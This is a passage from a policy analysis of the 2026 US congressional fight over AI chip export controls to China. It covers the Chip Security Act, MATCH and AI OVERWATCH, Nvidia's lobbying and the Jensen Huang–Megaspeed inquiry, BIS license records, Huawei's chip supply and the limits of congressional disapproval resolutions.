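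The Chip Security Act is aimed at diversion. Mast's bill would govern licenses for Chinese buyers, which smugglers do not apply for. If a chip sold to a company in Malaysia turned up in China, a location check could reveal it. The check would not recover the chip, but it would give investigators a lead and might deter other buyers from diverting chips.

MATCH could weaken the claim that export controls help Huawei. Chinese chipmakers depend on machines from foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the machines need regular servicing. If China could not buy or maintain them, Huawei would find it much harder to make enough chips to fill extra orders. The bill gives allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Faisal reported that negotiators softened its servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines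 in China but would not be banned from doing so.

ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so MATCH could considerably strain relations with the Netherlands. AI OVERWATCH mainly restricts American sellers, but under MATCH, Washington would ask allies to accept losses for a U.S. policy.

### From Banks's amendment to Scott's support

According to reports from the week of Banks's announcement in July 2026, Chip Security and MATCH would join AI OVERWATCH in the Senate's defense bill. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "negative content about China" in the bill and warned of damage to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

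Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat the previous year's success. Mills, citing Politico, wrote that in September they stepped up contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials, asking the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had asked Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations during Xi's visit.

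The lobbying had a reasonable chance of success because the Senate had not yet adopted the chip measures. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On November 12, the chip security requirements and a ban on exporting very powerful chips were still in a proposed manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of the bill had assembled (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

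That same day Huang resigned over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. US authorities suspect her of spying for China; Beijing denies that she is a spy. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, but by then the politics had changed. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, said that Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion". House Speaker Mike Johnson said he favored limiting China's access to advanced chips and saw a "developing consensus" in Congress, Reuters reported.

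The economic arguments against the bill were no less valid after the scandal, but they were harder for Nvidia to present because lawmakers now wanted to know whether Chinese intelligence had influenced the company's most prominent advocate.

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, continued to oppose the chip measures. On November 17, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) called for a defense bill that would protect American technology "without harming the AI chip industry". A "clean" bill is one without unrelated additions. There is a good case for one here, because members who want to fund the military cannot easily vote against a chip rule in the same bill. But Congress has long used defense bills to pass unrelated measures, including the Export Control Reform Act.

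On December 3, Senate Banking chair Tim Scott approved AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang as the witness. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill, and Scott's position had been the main uncertainty. Politico called his support "a significant endorsement" and said he had not signaled it before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

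According to Faisal, who drew on Bloomberg's reporting, the package would ban Blackwell-class exports to countries of concern for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Banks's July summary of his bill had not mentioned this power, so the negotiators seem to have restored the central idea of Mast's original bill. As of December 4, the final text had not been released, but Bloomberg expected it within days. Its wording will determine whether Congress needs a joint resolution to block a sale, and whether members can force a vote on one.

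### Huang's changed position and the White House

Huang no longer seemed to oppose the legislation when he appeared before Scott's committee. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN AI, "and now you're saying you're for it?" According to Faisal, Huang said he did not recall the comment, so it is unclear how far Nvidia now supports the three bills.

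Nvidia has at least moved toward the aims of the Chip Security Act. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. A ban on Blackwell sales would also cost Nvidia less than it would have a year earlier. Because the company has stopped selling H200s to China, it would lose a future opportunity but no current income.

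The White House's position is harder to establish. Sacks opposed the bill in January, but neither his spokesperson nor the White House answered Reuters' questions about it, and Mast said administration staff had given technical help with the committee's version. In November the administration tightened its own controls on remote access. Trump has also stood by Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Trump's personal support for Huang does not necessarily mean he would reject a defense bill to protect Nvidia's sales.

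Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips.

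West may be too confident. Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law protecting social media companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, two days before its term ended. If he vetoed this year's bill, both chambers would again need two-thirds majorities to override him, and would have to vote before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

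## What license records, the Nvidia inquiry and chip supply show

Mast and his opponents disagree about facts as well as policy: who in China gets American chips, whether anyone can prevent diversion, how the sales affect Huawei, and whether Congress would ever block a sale. New evidence on these questions emerged in late 2026, some of it from records Mast released.

### Who gets the chips

On November 19, 2026, Mast used his authority under ECRA to publish license data that the Commerce Department normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,868 of them, or about 26%. The table groups the buyers listed in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for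 More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) by parent company.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Pentagon listing cited by the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | Yes |
| DiDi | | 75,000 | |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 | |
| Baidu | 43,000 | | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | | Yes |
| *Others* | *about 308,000 from both suppliers* | | |

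The recurring figure suggests that BIS let each of these companies buy at most 75,000 chips from each supplier. The licenses covered chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's closest equivalent, the MI325X.

BIS's tables date from May 11 and mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show that any chips arrived. Few chips had been delivered by the time Kessler testified in July. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

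Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. At an assumed price of $27,000 per chip, that would be about 90,000 H200s, a tenth of what BIS had approved for both suppliers. The report that 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with these figures. That many chips would have cost about $16 billion, and BIS had approved at most 580,000 Nvidia chips by May.

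The four buyers on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies had approval for 272,000 chips, over 30% of the total approved. The records do not show who received chips, but Chris McGuire, the former official whose estimates supporters of the bill have used, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to listed companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, noted that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Tencent had been on it since January 2025.

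The Pentagon can list a company for contributing to China's fusion of civilian and military industry, which may mean research ties or state support rather than work for the army. A listing is therefore weaker evidence than the list's name suggests. The list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases and does not ban chip exports.

Commerce replied that its approach followed the January rule and its additional security requirements. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complied with export law. None of them explained how reviewers had concluded that Tencent or Alibaba would keep the chips away from the military.

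The government could quickly determine how many chips were exported under its licenses, because exporters file an electronic record of each shipment. Military use is much harder to establish and would take inspections of Chinese data centers or intelligence about the work they do.

### Diversion and the Megaspeed case

License records cover only the sales that companies declare. Chips can also reach China through buyers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and BIS has only about a dozen officers abroad to check on buyers.

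Mast's committee was examining BIS well before the Nvidia scandal. Kessler defended the agency's budget before one of the committee's subcommittees in June 2025 and answered questions about H200 deliveries in July 2026. On May 31, 2026, BIS announced that the most advanced chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Officials disagreed about whether the rules had already required this, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). If the rules had not, Chinese subsidiaries abroad could have bought Blackwell chips legally for about 18 months, and investigators would not have counted those purchases as diversion.

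The investigation of Megaspeed in Singapore is the most prominent test of enforcement. According to a timeline published on November 16 by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents, accompanied by Singaporean police, inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

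The timeline gives some support to both sides. BIS noticed Megaspeed through its own monitoring, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. But BIS waited at least four months to ask for Nvidia's records, and 17 months after the inspection the two departments had announced no charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang put Nvidia's sales to the company at "a few billion dollars" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*). He also testified that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed's sites had found no evidence of smuggling (NPR, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*). Such visits can only confirm that chips are present on the day of the visit.

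Congress began its inquiry in November after the press reported an alleged relationship between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of having links to Chinese intelligence. Mast, John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, who chair three House committees, asked Jensen Huang for a closed-door briefing on how Nvidia guards against espionage. According to Peller and O'Brien, Mast said he would "absolutely" consider a subpoena if Jensen Huang did not answer.

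On November 12 the chairs wrote again and requested appearances by Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. They called the affair "a prime example" of why Congress should pass AI OVERWATCH and three other chip bills, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). The affair supports the Chip Security Act better than AI OVERWATCH, which would have covered Megaspeed only if BIS had treated it as Chinese.

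Huang and Teter agreed to voluntary interviews. On December 1, Huang answered questions under oath for about 11 hours and said "I do not recall" 138 times. He believed he had held a security clearance during his contact with Alice Huang, but could not name it and did not recall telling the government about her.

CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reported that Mast had accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness". Mast and Moolenaar repeated the phrase on December 4 in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The phrase has particular force here because US export rules treat deliberately avoiding the facts as a form of knowledge. A seller who suspects that a buyer will divert chips and deliberately avoids finding out can be as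 liable as one who knows. But the chairs applied the phrase to Huang's "role in our national security", not to a particular shipment, and his poor recall does not prove that he avoided learning about one.

In an interview the next day, Teter told lawmakers he was not in charge of export compliance, although they said Huang had portrayed him as responsible for it, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026). If neither man was responsible, it is unclear who at Nvidia had the authority to stop a suspicious sale. The company is now looking for its first chief compliance officer.

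Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted any. He denied giving Alice Huang sensitive information or thinking she was a spy, and China denies that she is one. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

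Nvidia's board has reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and a director. Nvidia said the board relied on advice from senior government officials in concluding that his return posed no security risk. The company's independent directors are still investigating.

Other cases show that diversion is a large business. Under Trump, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Another case involves 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server holds eight chips, a common design, that would be more than 7,000 chips. But prosecutions cover only the smuggling that investigators find, so they cannot show what share BIS prevents.

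Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted chips. Independent inspectors could establish how many are missing by matching serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that a Republican senator has also demanded Commerce's letters to Nvidia. The letters would show what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, and when.

### Huawei and China's chip shortage

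Huang repeated to the Senate his argument that limits on Nvidia's sales help Huawei. Selling more H200s to Chinese companies may take orders from Huawei if Huawei has chips it cannot sell. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, those H200s add to China's computing power and do little to reduce Huawei's sales.

Most of the evidence suggests a shortage. Kessler told the House subcommittee in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. A 910C has a total processing performance of roughly 12,800, so 600,000 of them would total about 7.7 billion. The chips that BIS approved for export would total about 15 billion, twice as much. This is close to Khawam's comparison of the January rule's volume limit with Chinese production. The 600,000 figure was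 only a plan, however, and Huawei may not have made that many.

Suppliers applied for licenses to send China 3.4 million chips, more than five times Huawei's planned output of the 910C. Some requests may have overstated demand in the expectation of cuts, but even a quarter of the total would exceed what Huawei planned to make.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. This suggests that chips, rather than power, are the main constraint on China's computing capacity. One site cannot establish the national total, however, since China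 may spread its chips over more places.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, provided the best recent evidence for Huang's side. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek also published the code it uses, which makes it easier for other companies to stop using Nvidia's CUDA software. This undermines the idea that Chinese developers cannot manage without CUDA. However, DeepSeek was describing running a finished model, not training one, and its statement does not show that Huawei can supply enough chips for either.

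Over the next year or two, large H200 sales would probably ease China's chip shortage more than they would slow Huawei. The longer-term effect is less certain. But while Beijing keeps most H200s out, Huawei can expect many of the orders that would otherwise go to Nvidia, whether or not Washington approves the sales.

A period of unrestricted H200 deliveries would be the best test. Lutnick and Sacks would have a strong case if Chinese companies canceled Ascend orders and Huawei cut production, while Mast would have one if Huawei still sold its entire output. Too few H200s were delivered in 2026 to show which would happen.

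### Whether Congress could stop a sale

Mast's bill relies on a resolution, which the president can veto because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a Supreme Court decision about immigration. In 1975 the House overruled immigration officials who had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, to stay in the United States. The law then let either chamber do this alone. The Court struck down that power by seven votes to two, holding that Congress was legislating when it changed a person's legal rights, so both chambers had to pass the measure and present it to the president.

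Congress had given itself a similar power to block arms sales by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature. *Chadha* left that power legally vulnerable, and in 1986 Congress replaced it with the joint resolution of disapproval that Mast adopted for chips. The president can veto such a resolution, and an override takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. The new Democratic majority in the House could pass a resolution more easily from January, but it would still need many Republicans to override a veto.

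Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales: Congressional Review Process*. It came closest in 1986, when both chambers voted against a missile sale to Saudi Arabia and President Reagan vetoed the resolution. The Senate's 66 to 34 vote to override him fell one vote short. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and no Senate override attempt got more than 46 votes.

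Supporters of congressional review can reply that it changes sales even when it doesn't defeat them. Reagan removed Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the Saudi package before he won the 1986 vote. In 1985, Congress passed an ordinary law delaying an arms sale to Jordan. Reagan signed it and later postponed the sale indefinitely. Senior members have also held up sales informally, because the State Department traditionally consults them before it formally notifies Congress and usually waits if one objects. Senators held up F-16 fighter jets for Turkey until Turkey approved Sweden's entry into NATO in January 2024.

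But these holds depend on the administration's cooperation. In 2019 the State Department declared an emergency to bypass objections to the Saudi and Emirati sales. In February 2025 it went ahead with more than $7 billion in arms for Israel while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, was still objecting. Commerce has no similar tradition of waiting for Congress on chips, and Mast's bill would not require it to wait beyond the notice period.

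Mast's release of the license data showed why advance notice could still be valuable. Members and reporters learned in November about approvals BIS had granted by May. Under the bill, the committees would have seen each proposed license before approval, in time to ask why Tencent was included. Nvidia had announced its halt in shipments two days before the release, so the release cannot have been the reason for it.

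Congress could give itself a stronger check without violating *Chadha* by banning every advanced chip sale to China that it hasn't approved by law. Supporters of a sale would then have to find the votes. The bill's ban on Blackwell-class chips works much the same way as long as its thresholds stay fixed. For the H200, opponents would have to find the votes to block a sale, so the bill's effect would depend mostly on whether BIS changes or withdraws licenses when the committees object.
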